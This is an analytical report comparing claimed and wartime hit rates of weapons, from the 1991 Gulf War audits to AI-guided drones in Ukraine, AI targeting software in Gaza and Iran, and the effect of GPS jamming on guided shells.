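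The auditors combined an Air Force research group's log of strikes on 862 targets, which listed the aircraft and bombs sent to each, with the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime damage reports, which covered only 357 of those targets. They also interviewed more than 100 pilots and read the units' own reports. A serious weakness of the combined records was that several types of aircraft often bombed a target before anyone photographed it, so the auditors could seldom tell from them which type had destroyed it.

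#### The F-117's hit rate

The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, was built to be hard to detect on radar and dropped laser-guided bombs at night. After the war, the Pentagon reported that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and that 1,634, or 80 percent, had hit. Lockheed, the manufacturer, called this accuracy "unprecedented". GAO gives no prewar estimate to compare with this figure.

To check the figure, the auditors went through the F-117 wing's own database, which listed 1,677 hits. They found that 535 of these, about a third, lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other entries. For 360 of the hits, the database also recorded how far the bomb had missed its aimpoint, up to 164.5 metres. Another 96 hits had no video, and in 69 cases the video was poor or did not show the impact. In 49 cases an analyst had written a remark that contradicted the hit, for example that the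 bomb was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker.

Some of these were probably real successes. Half of the 360 bombs with a recorded distance landed within about five metres, and a heavy bomb will usually wreck a radar at that distance. But in peacetime training the wing had treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error and counted any bomb without video as a miss, while in war it counted a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy. The recorded distances start at about five feet, so all 360 hits would have counted as misses under the training rules, as would the 96 without video. Air Force analysts were stricter with the A-10, crediting one tank for every three that pilots claimed without conclusive video.

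Aborted missions lowered the figure further. Crews dropped no bombs on 569 of the 2,271 scheduled strikes, 412 of them because of weather.

| What counts as an attempt and as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Bombs dropped, with hits as the wing reported them | 80% |
| Bombs dropped, with hits by the wing's peacetime training rules | about 60% |
| Bombs dropped, with only the hits that had clean evidence | 55% |
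| Scheduled strikes, of which 75 percent released a bomb | 41–60% |

A planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the last row, while a designer who wants to know how well the laser guidance works needs one of the first three. In its reply, the Pentagon accepted that the 80 percent figure was exaggerated but said that two bombs in five on target was still a great leap in accuracy. That understated the aircraft's accuracy, because the 41 percent figure includes strikes in which crews never released a bomb. Even on the harshest reading, more than half of the bombs they dropped hit.

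Lockheed also wrote that on the first night 30 F-117s struck 37 high-value targets and "collapsed" Iraq's air defence system. According to the wing's data, they hit 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets belonged to the air defence system, and the F-117s hit nine of those. When the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed 11 of the 15, it found only two damaged badly enough to need no further strike. Well over a hundred other aircraft also attacked air defences that night. An Air Force intelligence summary on the fifth day described the Iraqi system as "down but not out".

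The claim that stealth kept the F-117 safe is harder to judge. Iraqi fire did not damage any F-117s, but by the 3/*n* rule, zero casualties in the 1,702 strikes that released bombs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per 1,000, slightly above the average of 1.7 for all the aircraft in the study. The F-117s also flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which every type of aircraft was safer. Stealth may well have helped, but the record alone can't establish that it did.

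#### Sensors, cloud and smoke

Before the Gulf War, officials described the aircraft's target sensors as working in "adverse", "poor" or "all" weather. The auditors found that this was true only for unguided bombs, which crews could aim through cloud by radar, though not very precisely. Every guided weapon in the campaign needed clear air, because infrared cameras, television cameras and laser beams lose a target behind cloud, smoke, dust or even high humidity. The weather that winter was the worst in the Gulf for 14 years. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the campaign's 43 days and more than half on 21.

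The Pentagon replied that the physical limits of laser and infrared sensors had been well known before the war. Engineers probably did know them, but the manufacturers were less careful in their advertisements and annual reports.

| Maker and product | Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, F-16 fighter | Performs its mission "No matter what the weather, day or night" | Cloud, haze and smoke impaired its guided missiles and sometimes made them unusable |
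| Grumman, A-6E attack aircraft | Destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night" | The same conditions limited its infrared sensor and laser |
| McDonnell Douglas, Tomahawk cruise missile | "Can be launched ... in any weather" | The weather problem lay mainly at the target, where the missile relied on optical matching |
| Texas Instruments, Paveway III laser guidance | "one target, one bomb" | In a sample of 20 targets, every one received at least two bombs, and the average was four |

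Some of these firms told GAO's auditors that they had little information of their own and had relied partly on hearsay. GAO noted that the companies' statements were about as accurate as those of Pentagon officials, so an analyst can't assume that official figures are more reliable than the ones in a company's brochure.

Flying high made the sensors' problems worse. After early losses, a general ordered pilots to stay above roughly 12,000 to 15,000 feet, where most Iraqi guns could not reach them. From there some F/A-18 pilots were looking at targets up to seven miles away, and they told the auditors that even aircraft hangars looked "tiny". Wind also pushed bombs off course. Pilots had trained mostly to bomb from low level, so few crews had practised using their sensors and weapons at these ranges.

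In other ways the war was easy for guided weapons. The desert was flat and open, Iraqi tanks sat for weeks in recognisable formations, and Iraq used little or no electronic jamming. These advantages make the weather figures more worrying for a forecast about another place. Cloud lies below 3,000 feet about 9 percent of the time over Baghdad, 33 percent at Osan in South Korea and 64 percent over St Petersburg.

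#### The Tomahawk's 98 percent

The Pentagon told Congress that the Tomahawk's launching system had a success rate of 98 percent. That was accurate, as 282 of the 288 missiles launched reached cruise flight, but it measures only the first step in the kill chain. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent had hit their targets. The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later reviewed imagery for 230 missiles. The hit rate is blacked out in the public version of their study, but GAO reports that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit. So the hit rate can't have been much above half, and it was probably lower because some missiles arrived and missed. The study also used a generous definition of a hit, which included missiles that landed in the dirt if a few fragments scratched the target.

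### The Air Force's side

Defenders of the Air Force thought the comparisons unfair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an Air Force Association editorial, appeared soon after the unclassified summary. It quoted the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Paul Kaminski, who objected that the auditors had averaged all the strikes between two damage assessments. A strike on the first night, against intact defences, counted the same as one weeks later. Planners had also given the hardest targets to the most precise weapons. The magazine wrote that the F-117s flew about 2 percent of the combat sorties but attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets. In The Spokesman-Review's *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons*, Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, likewise said that comparisons with older weapons were impossible because the complex ones had faced the toughest defences.

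One fair objection to GAO's ranking of aircraft is that they attacked different kinds of targets. GAO counted an attack as a success if it fully achieved its aim. The older F-111F took part in 3.2 successes for every failure, the F-16 in 1.5 and the F-117 in 1.4. These ratios don't show that the F-16 and F-117 were equally good, because an F-117 sent to a buried bunker and an F-16 sent to a supply depot were doing different jobs. GAO also compared the F-117 with the F-111F on targets that both had attacked with the same bombs, and the F-111F still had more reported hits. This partly answers the objection, though conditions may have been very different when each aircraft attacked.

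Kaminski's argument doesn't apply to the F-117's hit rate, because the auditors took that rate from the wing's own list of bombs without averaging across aircraft. It doesn't justify the claims about weather either.

The dispute over "one target, one bomb" is about what to count. The magazine put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 176 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War, and called that hardly grounds for complaint. The GAO sample, which averaged four, consisted mostly of hardened shelters, bunkers and bridges. The Pentagon pointed out that such targets often need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. Planners also sent spare bombs because damage reports arrived late. At least seven bombs hit one bunker, although the third and fourth had already destroyed it. The slogan was useless for planning, because a commander who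 had bought one bomb per target would have run out early, but dismissing guided bombs because of the slogan would have been a far bigger mistake.

### Weapons that beat expectations

In Vietnam in 1972 and 1973, after years of complaints about the Sparrow and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, only 11 percent of Sparrow launches and 19 percent of Sidewinder launches hit their targets. In the 1991 war, newer versions hit with 51 and 67 percent of launches, according to CSBA. A forecast based on the Vietnam figures would have been too low by a factor of more than four for the Sparrow and about three and a half for the Sidewinder. The increase was due partly to better missiles and partly to the opponent, since much of Iraq's air force hid or fled to Iran.

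Coalition aircraft also survived better than planners had expected. In the first five days, Iraqi fire destroyed or damaged an average of 6.2 aircraft a day. At that rate, the total for the war would have been about 267. The actual total was 86, including 38 losses. Coalition forces had knocked out much of the radar network, and commanders had ordered pilots to fly higher, which also made their bombing less accurate. Forecasts of heavy casualties among American ground troops were too high as well.

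### The cases side by side

Each value in the table is a wartime figure divided by the estimate or claim made for it. A value below 1 means the weapon did worse than estimated or claimed.

| Case | Estimate or claim | When made | Measured in war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, 1965–68 | about 70% of launches | Before the war | 8% | about 0.1 |
| Sidewinder, 1965–68 | about 65% of launches | Before the war | 16% | about 0.24 |
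| Mark 14 torpedo | No rate; one of two live shots worked | Before the war | 3 ships sunk by 96 torpedoes | Not comparable |
| British night bombers, 1941 | Crew reported attacking the target | During the war | One in three within five miles | about 0.3 |
| Patriot against Scuds | 41 of 42 | During the war | Strong evidence of a kill in 9% | Not comparable |
| Tomahawk | 85% hit | After the war | about half at most | 0.6 or less |
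| F-117, bombs dropped | 80% hit | After the war | 55–80% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Sparrow, 1991 | 11%, the 1972–73 rate | Before the war | 51% | 4.6 |
| Sidewinder, 1991 | 19%, the 1972–73 rate | Before the war | 67% | 3.5 |

Only the first two rows give a ratio between peacetime tests and war, and they cover two missiles of one generation in one war. The ratios for the night bombers, the Tomahawk and the F-117 are between claimed results and checks of those claims, and the ratio for the 1991 missiles is between two wars. Because these ratios measure different things, an average of the column would be meaningless.

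A longer list of the same kind would not solve the problem, because people are more likely to remember and list the disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 new weapons go to war. Four have a test-to-war ratio of 0.2, eight have 0.6 and eight have 0.9, so the average is 0.64. Historians write about all four disasters, two of the middling weapons and one of the good ones, and the average of those seven is 0.41. An analyst using the written history would forecast 33 percent for a munition that scored 80 percent in realistic tests, when 51 percent would have been right on average.

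The choice of which weapons to study adds to the bias. Congress asked for the 1991 study because its members suspected exaggeration, and an unglamorous weapon that works is unlikely to get an audit lasting more than three years. Whole books cover the Sparrow's poor years, while its good year usually gets a sentence.

Another kind of selection really does lower the ratio, and analysts should allow for it. Buyers choose the weapon that did best in the trials, and the best result usually includes some luck. If five competing munitions each have a true hit rate of 70 percent and each fire 20 shots, the best will score a little over 16 hits on average, or about 82 percent. If the army buys that one and it still hits 70 percent of the time in war, its test-to-war ratio is 0.86, even if the enemy, weather and untrained crews have no effect. The effect of selection shrinks with more shots and grows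 with more competitors, so the winner of a short contest among many companies deserves a larger discount.

For a munition that has been through realistic trials, a ratio of combat rate to test rate between 0.5 and 0.9 is a defensible first guess, though the Vietnam missiles show that 0.1 is possible. This range is a judgement, because the data are too thin to calculate one. The ratio can't be used for a weapon that has only flown in company demonstrations, because there is no proper test rate to multiply.

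### Causes that carry over to AI systems

The magnetic exploder is the closest item in this list to a machine-learning model. It responded to a pattern, the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and its builders tuned it where the background field hardly varied. The background field was different in the Pacific, and the device fired when no ship was there. Machine-learning researchers would call this change distribution shift.

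The depth recorder's problem can also arise with vision models, because developers often use one model to help label the images on which they test the next. If the labelling model mistakes a certain truck for a launcher, the tested model can make the same mistake and still get a perfect score. The remedy in 1942 was a fishing net, which was crude but shared no parts with the torpedo. The equivalent for a vision model would be a set of images labelled by people who had checked on the ground what was there.

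Cloud, smoke and dust hinder most AI-enabled munitions as they did the bombers of 1991, because both use the same kinds of camera. Software can sharpen a hazy picture, but it can't recover a vehicle that is entirely hidden. A small drone may fly below the cloud, but this brings it closer to the guns. Low cloud can still stop attacks, as it did when the crew near Pokrovsk aborted a mission. The figures for St Petersburg are therefore a reasonable guide to the problems a brigade in Lithuania could face.

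Crews will also change how they use a weapon when using it as designed becomes dangerous. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews flew higher to avoid air defenses. A drone crew might launch from farther away or attack at dusk, so a model trained on large, well-lit images would have to find a target that is dim or only a few pixels wide. Testers can prepare for this by asking experienced soldiers how they would use the system in combat and testing it that way.

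An AI-guided munition can still have mechanical faults comparable to the Mark 14 torpedo's jammed firing pins and badly placed hydrostats. The HX-2's catapult trouble in late 2025 was one example. A fault at one stage can also hide faults at later stages, as happened with the Mark 14. If most drones fail at launch, the few that remain provide little evidence of how well the drones track a moving vehicle. When a company announces that it has fixed the launcher, an analyst should expect the overall hit rate to rise by less than the fix seems to promise, because failures at a later stage may then become visible.

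Repairs should be faster than they were in 1942, because a company can send new software to the front in days, whereas the Navy had to modify its torpedoes by hand. But according to Matthews, most of the 21 months passed while the Bureau refused to believe the complaints and insisted that the submariners were at fault. A developer that attributes every complaint to operator error will be just as slow.

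## How AI-enabled weapons and targeting systems have performed in recent wars

The closest comparisons for a new AI-enabled weapon are those already used in war. Both sides in Ukraine now fly drones with onboard vision models, and Israeli and American staffs have used software to find targets in Gaza and Iran. These wars have produced far more strikes than any trial could, but those who publish the results rarely say how many attempts they counted.

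### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI on Ukrainian drones is used only to steer them at the end of the flight. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter, watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it into the target. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where portable Russian jammers protect vehicles and hills or buildings block the signal. Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, then steers the drone to the target the pilot has marked on the screen.

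In July 2024, before AI software for first-person-view (FPV) drones was widely used, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets in 30 to 50 percent of strikes, and new pilots in as few as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

By March 2025 the prediction seemed to have come true. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if the 80 percent figure had not circulated as a forecast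 since at least the previous summer. Bondar also noted that current systems hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably strike a tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

The most useful count from the front covers ordinary piloted drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a first-person-view (FPV) drone team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its sorties. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives enough of the reasons for failure to reconstruct 100 typical flights.

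| Result | Flights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the target and the warhead went off | 43 |
| Drone hit the target but the warhead failed | about 10 |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | about 3 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3 |
| Everything else, such as misses, crashes and dead batteries | about 10 |

Software that keeps steering after the link fails can help mainly with the 37 or so flights in every 100 lost to radio trouble. If it rescued all of them and they then did as well as the other 63, the share of flights ending in a hit and an explosion would rise from 43 percent to 43/63, or about 68 percent. Counting duds that reached the target as hits would raise the share to 53/63, or 84 percent. A company's "80 percent" and an army's 65 percent could therefore describe the same drone. The 68 and 84 percent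 figures are both optimistic, since a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target has nothing to lock on to.

Jajcay's 43 percent success rate also leaves out requests that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. Terminal guidance would have made some of the declined flights possible, but not those prevented by fog or a broken radio receiver. Jajcay served with one team and doesn't say how many sorties it flew, so his figures are only a rough guide to other units.

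Some users of the early software were unimpressed. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by David Hambling, quotes a drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard who called his tests "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80 percent without it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Bondar's interviewees had put the average range of target recognition in combat at one kilometre.

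These accounts are easier to reconcile if the software mostly helps weak pilots. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less, whereas Jajcay says that the standard FPV course takes about five weeks and still leaves graduates short of proficient. A brigade of new pilots might therefore gain a lot from the software, while an expert team might gain almost nothing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that preliminary results from one brigade showed its hit rate rising from 20 to 80 percent. That starting rate is less than half of Jajcay's, which left more room for improvement. Azhnyuk sells the product, so the average brigade probably gains less than he reported.

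None of these sources compares drones with and without the module under the same conditions. A fair test would have the same crews alternate between the two kinds on the same stretch of front and count every launch. Distinguishing a 90 percent success rate from a 70 percent one would take about 70 launches of each kind, which a busy brigade could complete quickly.

### How many drones carry it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using such drones at scale. Both had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which jammers can't affect. The Kyiv Independent later described last-mile targeting as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPVs, though based on simple machine vision. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale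 use on FPVs to 2025. He writes that in spring 2026 fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones with AI targeting began attacking Russian supply convoys within about 150 miles of the front.

Axe thinks the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay has largely been solved. Wide adoption shows that units find the software useful, but even a modest improvement would make it worth buying. A sortie costs about $500 in materiel by Jajcay's estimate, and Azhnyuk's module costs roughly $70. At those prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 43 to 49 percent. Adoption is therefore good evidence that the software helps, but not that it brings a fourfold improvement.

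A hit rate can also leave out part of the benefit. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a Reuters interview with a pilot who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the guidance. If crews use AI-guided drones for shots they would not otherwise have tried, the hit rate could stay the same while the number of destroyed vehicles rises.

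### Russia's lead in onboard AI

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described AI in Ukrainian systems in March 2026 as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". Russia seems to have gone further. In September Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Ukraine had fallen behind Russia in putting AI aboard combat drones, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине заявили об отставании от России в области дронов с ИИ* (2026), citing a Telegram channel. RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) reports that he named two autonomous Russian drones, the V2U and a new version of the Molniya. He said Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale.

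Both outlets are Russian, and RT belongs to the state, so they had a strong reason to publicise the remark. But an official who says his own side is behind is usually more believable than one who boasts, even if he may also be arguing for a bigger budget. His evidence, however, concerns equipment. Beskrestnov pointed to a type of attack drone whose storage has grown from 128 gigabytes to between two and four terabytes. Lenta.ru presents this as a sign of many more AI models on board, but the extra space could equally hold map images, which some drones compare with their camera view to navigate without satellites.

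Wreckage confirms that Russia is at least trying to build drones that pick their own targets. Ukrainian experts found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in drones launched at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to test this ability, according to a New York Times report summarised in Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). Ukrainian air-defence officials said that a drone with one of these systems killed three people there on 6 July. Dubow (2026) says in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the victims were civilians and that the drone had no connection to its original operator. The drone struck a petrol station, according to ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026).

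The weapon's recognition software failed if its developers wanted it to find military vehicles but worked if they wanted it to find fuel stations, and the wreckage isn't enough to determine which they intended. The amount of hardware is also a poor measure of performance. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems, but some of them are ordinary memory chips and sensors.

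The Lancet-3 is a better guide to Russian progress because outsiders have watched it for longer. In a video from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Shortly afterwards, the lock-on display vanished from Russian footage. By March 2025, Hambling thought that the faults had apparently been fixed, but that crews were using the lock-on function in only about a third of attacks. Neither side seems to have published a hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. In late October 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as the following year. His warning should be scored as a forecast.

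### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone destroys other drones in the air by ramming them or exploding beside them. Ukraine uses interceptors mainly against the Shahed-type attack drones, some now jet-powered, that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. In theory, software is better suited to this task than to attacking vehicles, because the target flies against open sky and a human pilot's commands arrive late. If two drones close at 100 metres a second, a delay of a tenth of a second changes the distance between them by ten metres, several times the target's wingspan.

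*Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 55 percent of Russian jet drones in September 2026. That figure counts drones shot down by any means, so it is not the hit rate of interceptors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 jet drones attack. Missiles and guns destroy 25, and crews launch 120 interceptors at the rest and destroy 30. The defence has stopped 55 percent of the drones, but only a quarter of the interceptors hit. If crews had destroyed those 30 with fewer launches, the interceptors' hit rate would be higher and the overall figure would still be 55 percent.

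Reported results from demonstrations are much worse. Marc Lange, who writes about military technology as techwars (2026), said in October 2026 that most interceptor demonstrations end with few or no target drones brought down. He blames sensors and control software, including the AI, which he says are hard to train and sometimes glitch. Lange gives no counts, so "most" is his impression, though an informed one, since he says he tests such claims himself. He also has a newsletter series on the subject to promote.

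Weapons rarely do worse in demonstrations than in war, and the most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different machines. Startups demonstrate interceptors that are supposed to find and hit the target on their own, whereas Lange points out that Ukraine employs thousands of interceptor pilots and crews. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on FPV technology and lacked the AI found in Merops, an interceptor made by a company that belongs to former Google head Eric Schmidt. Crews at war have also had months of practice, and they stop ordering designs that don't work. Ukraine's results therefore support buying interceptors together with trained pilots, but they provide little evidence about interceptors sold as needing no pilot. Buyers of those should start from Lange's demonstrations until someone publishes a count.

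### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Targeting software has been used most intensively in Gaza since October 2023 and in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Both wars have public strike counts but no public count of mistakes.

Israel's army used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said in an interview that year that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system had produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. By his figures, the system produced targets more than 700 times as fast. The number of strikes rose much less. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war, roughly 100 to 120 a day. The software accounts for only part of that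 fourfold rise, because Israel also dropped bombs at a far higher rate and, according to its critics, tolerated more civilian deaths per strike.

Another program, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved it for wide use after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent belonged to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

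The army rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that being in the database did not make anyone a lawful target. The two sides disagree about how much checking people did, which outsiders cannot observe. The officers had direct knowledge, but they were anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift blame onto the machine or their superiors. The army has an interest in denying that a machine chose whom to kill.

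Even if the 90 percent accuracy figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. The figure is also subject to sampling error of a few percentage points. With a sample of 300, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 percent. The definition of a militant used in the sample matters more. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data had included employees of Gaza's interior security ministry, whom he would not have counted as fighters. An error rate measured against a definition that broad would be too low.

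The number of targets also depends on a cut-off that people can change. This kind of software ranks candidates by score, and a commander who wants more targets lowers the cut-off. Suppose that 95 percent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are militants, and 88 percent of the next 27,000. The average for all 37,000 is still about 90 percent, but the error rate among the added people is more than twice as high as among the first 10,000. An army can therefore report more targets and an average accuracy that sounds unchanged, while the added targets are increasingly likely to be mistakes. An analyst should ask for the accuracy of the last thousand targets on the list as well as the average.

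American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in Iran, about 340 a day, and there is no public count of Maven's mistakes among them. The Army's 2024 comparison of Maven with its own analysts can't be used to estimate that number. It tested how well an older version recognized objects in images, whereas many targets in Iran were probably fixed sites that American intelligence had known about for years. People reviewed Maven's proposals, but each percentage point of wrong identifications that survived review would have meant about 130 misdirected strikes.

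Speed is easier to document than accuracy because computers automatically time-stamp every proposed target and log every strike. To establish that a target was wrong, someone has to find out who or what was there, often in enemy territory and after a bomb has destroyed much of the evidence. People may also disagree about whether a target was wrong, as they do about policemen in Gaza. Missed targets are even harder to count because nobody keeps a list of the launchers the software failed to notice. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen strikes afterwards would be enough to detect an error rate of 10 percent, and armies could keep the results secret until after the war.

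### Why combat figures are biased too

Hit rates from combat are more realistic than test results because the enemy was real. But the counts are less reliable, because the people counting are busy, under fire, and often have something to gain.

Ukraine awards its drone units points for strikes that they can confirm on video, and units can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This encourages crews to record their results, which helps analysts, but also to report damaged vehicles as destroyed. Units' supply preferences can also bias their reports. A unit that wants more of a manufacturer's drones will tend to praise them, while one that would prefer a different model may dwell on their failures.

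Videos confirm hits but seldom show the number of attempts. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's announcement that Ukrainian drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video. This count of successes is unusually well documented, but it is compatible with a hit rate of 43 percent in about 1.9 million attempts or 10 percent in about 8.2 million. Jajcay, who also saw the ordinary sorties, says that the spectacular attacks familiar from social media are rare exceptions.

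Hits by AI-guided drones are hard to confirm from video because the drones' main purpose is to keep flying after the video link is lost, so the crew may never see the impact. Unless another drone is watching, as in an attack that CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes, someone has to decide whether to record a hit, a miss or nothing. If crews leave out flights whose endings they didn't see, the hit rate covers only flights on which the link survived, where the AI mattered least. If they assume a hit because the lock was good, the rate will be too high.

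Different units also hit the same target. Jajcay found that the vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone, had already struck successfully. A vehicle disabled by a mortar and then hit by two FPVs can appear in three units' reports. Repeat strikes inflate the count of destroyed vehicles and probably raise the drones' hit rate too, because a disabled vehicle can't drive away. Air Force analysts had to discount A-10 pilots' claims of destroyed tanks in 1991, and there is no obvious reason to think that drone crews are more careful.

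Stock records can correct some of this. Most FPVs fly once, so the number a brigade has used up is a fair count of its attempts, including drones that never took off. If a brigade received 1,000 drones, has 100 left and can confirm hits on 250 separate targets, its hit rate is 250 out of 900, or 28 percent. A manufacturer could make its claimed hit rate more credible to buyers by publishing deliveries and confirmed targets for a few brigades chosen before the results were known.

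### Which claims have held up

The claims that have held up best concern narrow tasks that follow a human decision, such as keeping a drone on a target that a pilot has marked even when an enemy jams the link. For an FPV drone with terminal guidance and an ordinary crew, a reasonable starting estimate is that 40 to 70 percent of launches end in a hit with a working warhead. The lower end is roughly what a competent team managed without AI, and the upper end assumes that the software defeats nearly all jamming. This estimate is a judgement based largely on one team's figures. The popular figure of 80 percent is believable as the share of locked-on drones that reach their target, but it is not a suitable estimate for all launches.

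There is much less evidence for claims that a machine can do the whole job. Russian drones that choose their own targets have killed people, and autonomous interceptors exist as products, but there is no base rate of success for either. An analyst forecasting either should start with a wide range, well below the figure for piloted versions, and update it quickly once somebody publishes the number of launches as well as hits.

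An analyst can accept that targeting software makes a staff faster, after checking how much of the added speed resulted in strikes. The software's accuracy in war remains unknown, even to most of the people who rely on it. A government that claims to have measured it should be able to say how many strikes it investigated, who selected those strikes for investigation, and what counted as a mistake.

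## How fast enemy countermeasures reduce performance

Soldiers who face an effective weapon study it and often find a way within months to make it miss. Any forecast of a hit rate therefore needs a date, including the estimate of 40 to 70 percent for AI-guided FPV drones. In spring 2024, senior Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that they expected the weapons then working well to become much less effective within a year.

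### Satellite-guided weapons under Russian jamming

The best-measured decline in performance is Excalibur's. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates, and Ukraine received it in March 2022. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) reports that it hit its target 70 percent of the time at first, and that most misses happened because the people calling for fire reported the wrong coordinates. A year later, the shells suddenly began to miss, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*.

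The cause was jamming. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out with noise on the same frequency. A Russian jammer's noise fills a cone of sky above it, and any shell, bomb or aircraft that crosses the cone may lose track of its position.

Researchers in Ukraine collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 percent in January to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August, which raised the number of shells needed per confirmed hit from about two to about 17. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments with similar figures, adds that gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many impacts went unobserved. If observers saw only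 a third of impacts in August and the researchers counted the rest as misses, the true hit rate that month would have been about 18 percent, still a steep fall from January.

Accounts differ on how quickly Excalibur's hit rate fell. Patt told a congressional committee that it dropped from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024)). He credits his Ukrainian examples to Watling, so he is not an independent source for the two percentages. Both timings could be right if Russia introduced jammers sector by sector. A battery facing a new jammer might lose most of its hits within weeks, while the average for the whole front took months to fall. Officials' impressions were less reliable than the counts. In August 2023, the month of the 6 percent figure, a Western official told The Economist that Excalibur was hitting its targets again (*Electronic warfare* (2023)).

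No fix for Excalibur came in time to keep it in use. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using it, partly because each shot required time-consuming calculations and programming, and the United States stopped supplying it in late 2023. *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that a variant with its own target seeker passed a key test in December 2025, more than two and a half years after its problems began.

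The JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary aircraft bombs, did better because its makers fixed it quickly. It surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet to three quarters of a mile. The Americans made sure each bomb picked up a good GPS signal before it left the aircraft, and improved guidance systems arrived in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, but it was above 60 percent for much of the year.

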